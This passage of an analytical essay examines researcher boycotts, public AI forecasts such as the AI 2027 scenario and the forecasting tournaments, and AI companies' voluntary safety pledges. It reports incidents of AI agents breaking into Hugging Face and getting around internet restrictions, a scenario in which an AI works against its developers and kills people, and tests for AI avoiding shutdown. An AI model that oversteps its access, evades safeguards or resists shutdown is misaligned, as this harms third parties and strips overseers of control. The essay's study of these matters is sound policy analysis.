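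How easily signers can be replaced also depends on whose conduct they want to change. Google would have struggled to replace its staff, but the Pentagon could easily get others to do the work. Similarly, an AI researcher who refuses to train a dangerous model may force her employer to stop, but a rival company may still train a similar one.

This evidence is weak. With eight cases and three questions, a pattern could easily appear by chance, and anyone who knows how a case ended will be tempted to conclude that the target must have needed the signers. A fairer test would be to answer the three questions from documents written before the outcome.

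Choosing well-known cases also introduces bias, because boycotts often become famous by succeeding. Suppose researchers start 100 large boycotts and 100 small ones, and 10 of each succeed. If people remember all the large ones but only the small ones that worked, they will remember 10 successes in 100 large boycotts and 10 in 10 small ones. A reader would conclude that small groups of eminent scientists almost always succeed. The 11 signers of 1974 and the 50 or so researchers who boycotted KAIST may look impressive partly for this reason.

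Less famous attempts are less encouraging. Time's *Doomsday* names one precedent for the 1974 moratorium. In 1939, a handful of physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and others followed. American physicists agreed to hold back such results only in 1940, after the war had begun, and few people would now cite the episode as a precedent if they hadn't.

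The bias makes any success rate calculated from the table too high. It distorts the comparison between targets that needed the signers and targets that did not less, provided that success added equally to the fame of both kinds of case. Someone could check this by following every boycott pledge that researchers started in a given year, including those that attracted only a dozen names, for five years.

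## Public predictions

A researcher who publishes a forecast gives up nothing at first, whereas joining a boycott means giving up some work straight away. But the forecaster may later have to admit in public that she was wrong. Forecasters hope that this risk will make others take them seriously, and that people will change their minds, and perhaps their policies, once events have settled the question.

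### What a dated forecast is for

If a forecast has a date and a clear test, the forecaster cannot easily reinterpret it afterwards, and others can use the result to judge whom to trust. People who disagree can also use such a forecast to settle in advance what evidence should change a policy, as they do with if-then commitments.

How easily a prediction can be judged depends on its wording. *2025 in AI predictions* collects forecasts for that year and checks them against events. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. It rates this claim "mostly false" and notes that the uneven abilities of current systems make it hard to judge. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 on AGI by the end of 2025, defining AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems as competently as he could. It rates that prediction as false.

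A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill when the forecasts are probabilities, so it takes many questions to separate skill from luck. Another entry put a 60% chance on an OpenAI model solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems in 2025, and none did. That forecast gave failure a 40% chance, and a forecast of 5% for success would have given it 95%. The failure therefore favours the more doubtful forecast by a factor of only about 2.4 (0.95 ÷ 0.40).

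A scenario differs from a prediction because its author may think the whole story unlikely. Each added detail makes the whole story less likely. Five independent details, each 70% likely, have a 17% chance of all coming true. But the details help readers say which step they reject.

Some warnings are meant to prevent what they predict, which makes it hard to tell afterward whether they were accurate. Before 2000, programmers warned that many computers would misread the new year's date. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, few serious failures followed, and people still argue about whether the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated. A forecaster can reduce this problem by stating a condition ("if nobody makes repairs, these systems will fail"), though nobody can score the forecast if the condition is not met. She can also forecast something that her warning is unlikely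 to affect, such as a test score that AI systems would reach before becoming dangerous.

### Why the same evidence can widen a disagreement

Suppose a test gives an alarming result 80% of the time if AI is dangerous and 20% of the time if it isn't. An alarming result is four times as likely if the danger is real, so it multiplies the odds of danger by four. For someone who puts the probability of danger at 25%, the odds rise from 1:3 to 4:3, a probability of about 57%. For someone who starts at 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99, a probability of about 4%.

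| | Worried person | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| After an alarming result | 57% | 4% | 53 points |
| After a reassuring result | 8% | 0.25% | 7 points |

Both people reasoned correctly from the same result, but the alarming result more than doubled the gap between their estimates. A result would have to be 33 times more likely if the danger were real than if it were not to raise the sceptic's estimate to 25%, and the same result would raise the worried person's to 92%.

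Before the test, each person expects the other's estimate to move closer to their own, but expects no change on average in their own. The sceptic expects the worried person's estimate to fall to about 18% on average, while the worried person expects the sceptic's to rise to about 1.5%. This may be why people on both sides can be keen to settle an argument with a forecast, even when it then resolves very little of their disagreement.

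The calculation also assumes that both sides agree on what the result means. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still disagree by years about when AI will match humans, because one thinks benchmarks reveal less about general ability than the other does. In that case, the scores can turn out exactly as both predicted without changing either person's view.

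### Two attempts to bring forecasters together

The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the largest test of whether forecasters can persuade one another about such risks. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four months of work in 2022 by 80 superforecasters, who have strong records on short-range questions, and 89 experts on particular risks or on existential risk in general. The organisers couldn't check forecasts about 2100 in time to reward accuracy, so they also rewarded explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants worked in teams and competed for money, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

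AI experts and superforecasters did not converge on the risk from AI. The median AI expert's final estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the median superforecaster's was 0.38%.

Some of their shorter forecasts have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that events had settled by mid-2025, on which the two groups were about equally accurate overall. On AI, both had expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the chances they had assigned to what happened on three language-model benchmarks:

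| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The three results would favour the experts by a factor of about 17 if they were independent, but the same AI progress raised all three scores, so the true factor is much smaller. The results are still a reason to give the experts more weight on the speed of AI progress. They are less relevant to extinction, since a superforecaster can admit misjudging the speed and still doubt the danger.

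One explanation for the stalemate was that the two sides had not talked enough, so in April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a forum and met in pairs every fortnight to summarise each other's views. In later surveys, both groups could explain the other side's arguments well.

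The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the response of policymakers and the public as the reason. One went from 60% to 30%, partly because attention to the risk had led to "a public statement by most of the leading figures". This was probably the Statement on AI Risk, which appeared the day before the project ended. If so, the statement worked as a self-defeating warning for at least one expert, who thought extinction less likely partly because of it.

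The participants also searched for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds most. One of the best was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow a typical disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average. They also report that at least half the participants in each group could match the strength of a question that would move a sceptic from 1% to about 3.4% if the answer were yes and to 0.4% if it were no.

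The organisers had picked people who disagreed strongly, so these 22 were probably less likely to change their minds than most. In other fields, scientists who collaborate with their opponents report more change. In the survey behind *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that they or their adversary had updated their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. But respondents may remember themselves as more open-minded than they were, whereas the institute recorded its participants' numbers before and after.

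One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought the result counted against the side worried about AI risk. Long arguments about the future usually fail, the commenter wrote, and one that cannot persuade careful people with good track records is probably not good enough to be an exception. That is a fair reason for caution, but it carries less weight because superforecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve.

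The sceptics said that theory would not change their minds much, but that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. OpenAI's agents came close to providing one when they broke into Hugging Face. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would be an easy way to find out whether the sceptics meant it. Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their own peers change their minds, so one respected sceptic who publicly conceded might persuade more people than the break-in.

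### AI 2027

The best-known recent forecast is AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario that a small non-profit, the AI Futures Project, published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like" held up well, although he predicted American limits on chip exports to China about two years later than they happened. Scott Alexander, who wrote that assessment, also helped write AI 2027, so he is not a neutral judge.

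In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates coding in early 2027, and China steals its model. AI then speeds up its own development and far surpasses the best humans at every mental task by the end of the year. Staff find signs that the system is working against them, and a committee votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and is lucky that the design works.

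Eli Lifland, another author, said in AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. They tried to choose the most likely outcome for large matters such as timing, but gave the AI's specific goals in the story perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of being right. They could not just choose the most likely event for each month, because the story would then leave out any extraordinary event with a 3% chance of happening in a given month. Over two years, such an event is slightly more likely than not to happen (1 − 0.97²⁴ = 52%). They added the second ending partly to avoid seeming too sure of the first.

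In early 2026, the AI Futures Project assessed its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). It found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, and that most of the descriptive predictions were on track.

| Prediction | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
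| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's margin over its American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The authors used the 65% to recalculate their dates. The start of 2027 was 21 months away when they published, and dividing 21 by 0.65 gives about 32 months, which moves that date to late 2027. The same calculation moves the end of 2027 to mid-2029. Because they expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, they then shifted the whole period to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

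The 65% figure is less reliable than it looks. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead of the categories gives 75%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, so the AI Futures Project preferred the lower figure. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew either at the predicted pace or a third more slowly, depending on whether the comparison is with the project's original model or with the graph it published, which contained an error. The project admitted that some of its descriptive predictions were already true when it made them. One reader of its assessment also remarked that nobody can grade a claim that a model is "aligned" (has the goals its makers intended) until something goes wrong.

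Still, few people who publish warnings check them in public, and this team chose the less flattering average. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 at publication to about 2030. AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported slightly shorter timelines than the project's previous forecast.

Newspapers made the change look larger. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes the Guardian, the Washington Post and others for comparing the team's old most likely year with its new median. The median, the date by which an event has an even chance of happening, falls later than the most likely year when the forecaster also allows for a long delay. Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* did quote Kokotajlo saying that his estimates were already later than 2027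 when he published. But a title with a year in it was likely to get more attention than that caveat, and Lifland thinks it led many readers to fix on the date.

Lifland was also disappointed that few people responded with good scenarios of their own. At least one critic published predictions, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*. He forecast that by the end of that year nothing particularly scary would have happened and AI would still not be meaningfully improving itself. Scoring the first prediction would mean deciding whether the break-in at Hugging Face was particularly scary.

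### What officials did with the scenario

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read AI 2027, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In May 2025 he told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read it. Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo a few days earlier, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on. In February he had told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Reading the scenario may have made him more open to a pause, or he may have answered differently because Douthat asked a question that nobody had asked in Paris.

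Whatever Vance thought, the administration called its AI strategy that July *Winning the Race*. It changed course in 2026, when President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for evaluating the most capable models, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. But Platformer attributes the administration's second thoughts about safety to a new model. An official who had read AI 2027 might have understood that model's importance sooner. Showing this would take testimony or internal papers. So far, the evidence shows only that officials read the scenario and talked about it.

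Campaigners also used the forecast. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* cited it as a new argument for national security audits of advanced models, which the group had already recommended to the White House.

### The objection that such forecasts speed up the race

Another former OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had published a similar forecast in June 2024. In *Situational Awareness* he extended the trends in computing power and efficiency and concluded that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He expected AI to start automating AI research soon afterwards, and the American government to take charge of the work. He drew a more combative lesson than Kokotajlo did, arguing that the United States and its allies had to secure their laboratories and stay ahead of China.

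That November, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The idea resembles Aschenbrenner's, and he may have made it easier to propose. But the commission had spent two decades urging Congress to compete harder with China, so the resemblance alone does not show that he influenced the recommendation.

Critics worry that all such forecasts make the race worse. Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, calls AI 2027 practically marketing material for companies that want investors to believe AGI is near. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* mentions a related fear that dramatic dates encourage fatalism or reckless haste.

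A rough calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a government values winning the race at 10, coming second at −10, and losing control of AI at a further −100 whoever wins. If racing raises its chance of winning from 20% to 60%, the expected gain is 8, so it should race unless racing adds more than 8 percentage points to the risk of losing control. A forecast that persuades the government only that AGI is close makes racing look more urgent. The government will hold back only if it also believes in the danger, and the two forecasting projects suggest that this belief is much harder to pass on.

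Some politicians seem to have taken in only the first part. At a House hearing in June 2025, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* of humans fighting a rogue AI army (U.S. Congress, 2025). He called the scenario a wake-up call and warned that China was making an all-out push to dominate AGI.

The reply to the critics is that the race was already under way. Washington restricted chip exports to China in 2022. Trump's AI adviser David Sacks told him "We got to win" in January 2025, as Leo Schwartz reported in The Information, more than two months before *AI 2027* appeared. *AI 2027* therefore could not have started the administration's race, though it may have sped it up. *Situational Awareness*, published seven months before Sacks's remark, could have done either. The companies also didn't need outsiders to tell them that AGI might be near, since Sam Altman has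 publicly set his own company a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Investors could see that sales were growing, and the leading companies earned about twice what forecasters had predicted in a survey about 2025.

If outsiders kept quiet about short timelines, the companies would carry on with the same plans and the public would know less about them. This is a good argument for publishing predictions. It is also a reason to explain why AI could be dangerous as carefully as when it might arrive, as AI 2027 tried to do with its first ending. In July 2026 the AI 2027 team went further and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

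### Who changed position when a forecast resolved

The economist Bryan Caplan of George Mason University is the clearest example of someone who changed his mind after making a public prediction. In January 2023 he bet that no AI would earn an A on at least five of six of his exams before 2029. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one, but two months later GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. Caplan wrote, before the deadline, that he would probably lose, and that after decades of false alarms from AI enthusiasts, this one was real.

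Paul Ehrlich reacted differently to losing a more famous bet. Ehrlich, a biologist, had warned that a growing population would exhaust the world's resources. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next decade. Adjusted for inflation, their prices fell, and in 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. He continued to warn about population. He also argued, with some justification, that metal prices were a poor measure of environmental damage, although he had accepted that measure when he made the bet.

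Caplan's bet tested almost exactly what he doubted, whereas Ehrlich could lose his bet without having to give up his theory. To try to avoid that problem, the forecasting institute had opponents work together to look for cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their minds.

Among AI forecasters, Kokotajlo and Lifland have changed their published estimates most openly. They lowered their estimate of how much AI had sped up research in early 2025 after METR ran a randomised trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them. However, they have built their organisation around revising forecasts, so one would expect them to do this more than other forecasters.

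Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior adviser on AI, also reacted in public when Kokotajlo said that progress was slower than in the scenario. By Marcus's account, Krishnan was furious at having been sold a false story. But Krishnan had already defined the AI race, in Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications, a goal that does not depend on when AGI arrives. Marcus declared that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was", though that term runs until January 2029 and the year in the scenario's title has not yet begun.

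## Promises made by AI companies

Paul Ehrlich paid $576.07 when he lost his bet. An AI company that promises to hold back a dangerous model could lose billions of dollars by keeping its word, and outsiders often can't tell whether it has. They need some reason to expect the company to keep its promise once that becomes expensive.

### When a company has reason to keep its word

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of binding oneself in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A negotiator can gain by giving up options, because others then believe she will take the only one she has left. An army that burns the bridge behind it makes its threat to stand and fight believable. Promises work the same way. Schelling pointed out that companies benefit from their legal right to be sued, because without it few people would lend them money or sign contracts with them.

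Most promises by AI companies give nobody a right to sue, and breaking them may carry no other penalty. They can still be informative. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that a listener can learn from a speaker who faces no penalty for lying, if their interests are close enough. When a company says it will report its test results in a common format, rivals who want the same format can believe it, because the company gains nothing by misleading them. A promise to delay a profitable model is less believable, because everyone knows the company will be tempted to break it when the time comes.

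A company that cares only about money will keep such a promise when keeping it costs less than the expected loss from breaking it, which is the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss if caught (C < p × L). Suppose that keeping the promise means a delay that would cost $400 million in sales, and that being caught breaking it would cost $1 billion in lost customers, staff and goodwill. The company will then keep the promise only if the chance of being caught is above 40%. At 30%, for example, the expected loss is $300 million, so the company saves money by breaking the promise.

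Outsiders can catch a company breaking a promise only if they learn what it did and agree that this broke the promise. If the chances of these are 80% and 60%, the company has a 48% chance of being caught, which is enough to make it keep its word. If loose wording lowers the second chance to 35%, the chance of being caught falls to 28%, and the company breaks its promise. Vague wording can therefore protect a company just as secrecy does.

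A company can also announce that it has changed the promise. Suppose that the criticism and resignations that follow would cost it $250 million.

| Chance of being caught | Cost of keeping the promise | Expected cost of breaking it | Cost of openly withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $400 million | $300 million | $250 million |
| 50% | $400 million | $500 million | $250 million |

Withdrawing the promise is now the option that harms the company least in both rows. Better monitoring would not change this, because a company that openly withdraws a promise is not hiding anything. The company could make its promise more credible by also promising to give a year's notice before weakening it, but it would then need a reason to keep that second promise.

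Real companies do not follow this calculation exactly, because some executives keep promises they believe in and nobody can reliably estimate the cost of lost goodwill. But the condition does explain how a promise can become less credible even if its wording stays the same, because delaying a model costs a company more as its sales grow.

### The White House commitments

Researchers have checked the 2023 White House commitments more thoroughly than most promises in AI. Wang and colleagues assessed the 16 signatories on 30 indicators, using public documents up to the end of 2024. On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators (52% in the published abstract). OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

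| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
| Have people attack models to find dangers (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |

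The figure for model weights is less certain than the others. Wang and colleagues report an average of 17% in their summary, with 11 companies at zero, but 23% in their detailed results. The averages differ because Palantir has zero in the summary and full marks in the detailed results. The lower figure is probably right, because they also write that no company received full marks.

The high score for labelling is inflated, because many of the 14 companies with full marks made no models that produce sound or images and so had nothing to label. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment. Similarly, every company passed the indicator on joining a forum for sharing information, because all 16 belonged to the same government consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the more demanding indicator on sharing information with the government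 itself.

The companies had also promised less than the headlines suggested. The version that seven of them signed in July 2023 covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others released by then. A company that never built such a model could have ignored most of the text without breaking its promises. The version for companies that signed in September covered models more powerful than each company's own best existing model.

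Companies' own documents can also make their conduct look better than it is. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming and for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, describes a reward programme at OpenAI that excluded problems with the models themselves. It also cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week and planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. OpenAI may have improved by the end of 2024, but a reader who had only the company's own publications would not have learned that the tests were rushed.

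Low scores can also mislead, because only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish the work done under it. Wang and colleagues had no earlier scores and no non-signatories for comparison, so the scores cannot show what the commitments added. The companies' own accounts do not help much. When the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, asked signatories for a progress report, Schrantz (2025) replied for Amazon that it "continue[d] to invest" in safety in line with the commitments. Google described its practices as building on work it had begun in 2014. Both companies listed real activities, such as a $10 million fund for safety research that Google and others set up, but neither identified anything it would not have done anyway.

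### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if a model came close to posing them. In the extreme case, they promised not to develop or deploy the model. Sloan (2024), in *Tech companies have agreed to an AI ‘kill switch’*, noted that the agreement had no legal force and did not define the thresholds. The participants said they would define them by the next summit, in France in early 2025.

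Four more companies joined later. Of the 20 signatories, 12 had published frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six of the other eight as having no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two were IBM, which had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that all three Chinese signatories were among the eight that had not done what they promised.

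The deadline probably made some companies publish their frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the week or so before the French summit opened in February 2025, and it is hard to think of another reason why three rivals would have finished at almost the same time. But at most nine of the 12 frameworks can be due to the pledge, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs before the Seoul summit.

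The companies promised less in their frameworks than in the Seoul text. METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks contain conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight contain conditions for halting its development. So only eight of the 20 companies that promised not to develop a model whose risks they could not control had published conditions for halting development.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest with 34%, Cohere's lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Most companies qualified major steps, including pausing development, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving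 internal auditors.

Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework combining the best existing practice on each criterion from any of the 12 companies would score 54%, three times the median. At least one company had already put each of those practices in writing. The calculation is part of their answer to the objection that it is unfair to hold a young industry to the standards of aviation, though they accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. It does not prove that one company could adopt all the practices, and the scores assess documents rather than conduct.

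The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. METR had previously identified eight companies, including these four, that set conditions for halting development. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and the index recommended that Mistral publish a full one.

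The institute is not a neutral judge. It organised the 2023 pause letter, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the seven reviewers share its worries about advanced AI. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, since their customers can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair complaint about some of the index's 37 indicators, but it does not explain the missing framework, because Meta published one while it was releasing its weights.

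### Four promises under strain

A company's promise is best tested when it becomes expensive to keep. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over the next four years. The team was to work on controlling AI far more capable than humans, and it lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that his researchers had struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the work, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never come near giving it 20%.

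Altman replied to Leike that the company had more to do and was committed to doing it, and OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research groups. The four years do not end until July 2027, so OpenAI could still claim to be on track. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered only 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's supply grew tenfold, that amount would be only 2% of the total, and spreading it over four years would reduce the share further. OpenAI has never published how much computing power it used for this work, so the public learned of the shortfall only because people left.

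After staff protested over Project Maven, Google announced in June 2018 that it would not design AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It removed both exclusions in February 2025. On the company's blog, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis cited global competition for leadership in AI as a reason for the change. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together on national security. Human Rights Watch responded that the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace regulation.

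Google had a case for changing its policy, since Russia's invasion of Ukraine had persuaded many people that democracies needed better weapons. But its 2018 text did not limit the exclusions to peacetime. According to the Future of Life Institute, its competitors Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also went from banning military uses to seeking defence partnerships between 2024 and 2026.

Anthropic's pause pledge was the most ambitious of the four. In 2023 the company promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. The version of its policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping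 would not help anyone while rivals kept going. If only careful developers stop, careless ones will decide how safe the most advanced models are.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called such changes "moving goalposts" and said they had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but it was equally reasonable in 2023, when the company also had rivals that might not stop. The difference in 2026 was that Anthropic had far more customers to lose by pausing. The Seoul text, which Anthropic signed, contains no exception for a company whose competitors continue.

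The earlier policy did affect what Anthropic did, however. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, as the policy required, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. The safeguards were a burden to some customers, but adding them let Anthropic keep selling under its if-then commitment. It withdrew the part of that commitment that could have made it stop selling.

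OpenAI faced a similar test in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its framework, as quoted by METR, promised that once a model reached the "Critical" level of ability, safeguards would have to "sufficiently minimize" the risks during development, whether or not the company planned to release the model. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that several outside experts thought the break-in might have crossed the Critical threshold, and that OpenAI had not confirmed whether it had. The company said it had deactivated and encrypted the research model involved.

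On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that another unreleased model, Astra, would reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model, restricting the most dangerous cyber abilities to selected users. Later that month, after an agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI halted further training of its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of Astra's successor.

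OpenAI kept its promise on a narrow reading, since its framework required safeguards and the company delayed work to install them. A critic could reply that OpenAI itself judged whether the safeguards were sufficient, and that it strengthened them only after its agents had attacked another company. Based on evidence gathered before the attack, the Future of Life Institute had recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of using models internally before, rather than after, using them widely. It had also urged the company to remove its leaders' power to overrule their safety advisers.

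It is unclear how much of the delay the framework caused. Any company whose product had just broken into a business partner's systems would have had reason to pause and investigate, even without a written threshold. The framework may have mattered more in August, when OpenAI held back Astra before that model had caused any public incident. Internal messages from the week of 7 August could show whether staff argued for holding it back because of the framework or because they feared another scandal.

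| Promise | Who could see a breach? | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power (2023) | Staff only | Closed the team and published no figures |
| Google's ban on AI for weapons (2018) | Staff, and sometimes readers of public contracts | Withdrew the promise after more than six years |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause (2023) | Staff, in most cases | Withdrew the promise before it had paused |
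| OpenAI's safeguards at the Critical level (2025) | Staff, and the public after an accident | Delayed work, then released the model with restrictions |

Google and Anthropic both withdrew their promises openly, as one would expect if open withdrawal hurts a company less than keeping a promise or being caught breaking it. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to admit embedded evaluators, who would make secret breaches easier to detect but would do little to stop open withdrawals. These four cases are not a fair sample, though, because promises that companies keep seldom make news.

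### What happened in the chemical industry

Chemical companies have been making such promises for longer than AI companies, and researchers have been better able to measure the effects. In 1984 a leak of toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association for chemical manufacturers responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental principles and codes that its members had to adopt. For years the association did not require outside inspections or publicly punish members that ignored the codes.

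In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. They compared toxic releases from members' plants and other chemical plants between 1987 and 1996. Members were dirtier than other firms to begin with, and they improved more slowly after the programme started. King and Lenox thought weak enforcement had let poor performers join the programme, benefit from its reputation and change little.

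Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later reached an even less favourable conclusion, estimating that plants whose owners took part in Responsible Care had toxicity-weighted pollution about 16% higher than they would have had otherwise. An increase is surprising, and the estimate depends on how well the researchers corrected for differences between the firms. But neither study found an improvement due to the programme.

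The 33/50 programme differed because a government agency ran it and set numerical goals. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. Companies faced no penalty for refusing to join or for missing the goals. Releases had halved by 1994, a year ahead of schedule, and the EPA presented the programme as a success.

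Measuring from 1988 made the goals easier to meet, because companies received credit for three years of cuts they had made before being invited to join. A hypothetical plant that released 100 tonnes in 1988 and 65 in 1991 would already have met the first goal on the day it joined. If it then reached 50 tonnes in 1995, it could announce that it had halved its pollution under the programme, though only 15 tonnes of that cut came after it joined. It might have cut some of those 15 tonnes without the programme.

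Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna tested this in *Can Voluntary Pollution Prevention Programs Fulfill Their Promises?* (2007). They found that plants that polluted more were more likely to take part, but that taking part did not reduce their releases between 1991 and 1995. They attributed the decline in releases of the 17 chemicals to a trend that had already begun. Some earlier studies had credited the programme with a real reduction, so its effect remains in dispute. The 2007 result suggests that a pledge may not have worked even if its signers met the target.

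These results should be applied to AI with some care. Chemical companies were cutting a known pollutant with methods they mostly understood, while nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI system reliably safe. Dirtier firms were also more likely to join both chemical programmes, whereas the first companies to sign the White House commitments seem to have been those whose practices already fitted them. Comparing companies that joined with those that didn't can therefore understate the benefits of the chemical programmes and overstate those of the White House commitments.

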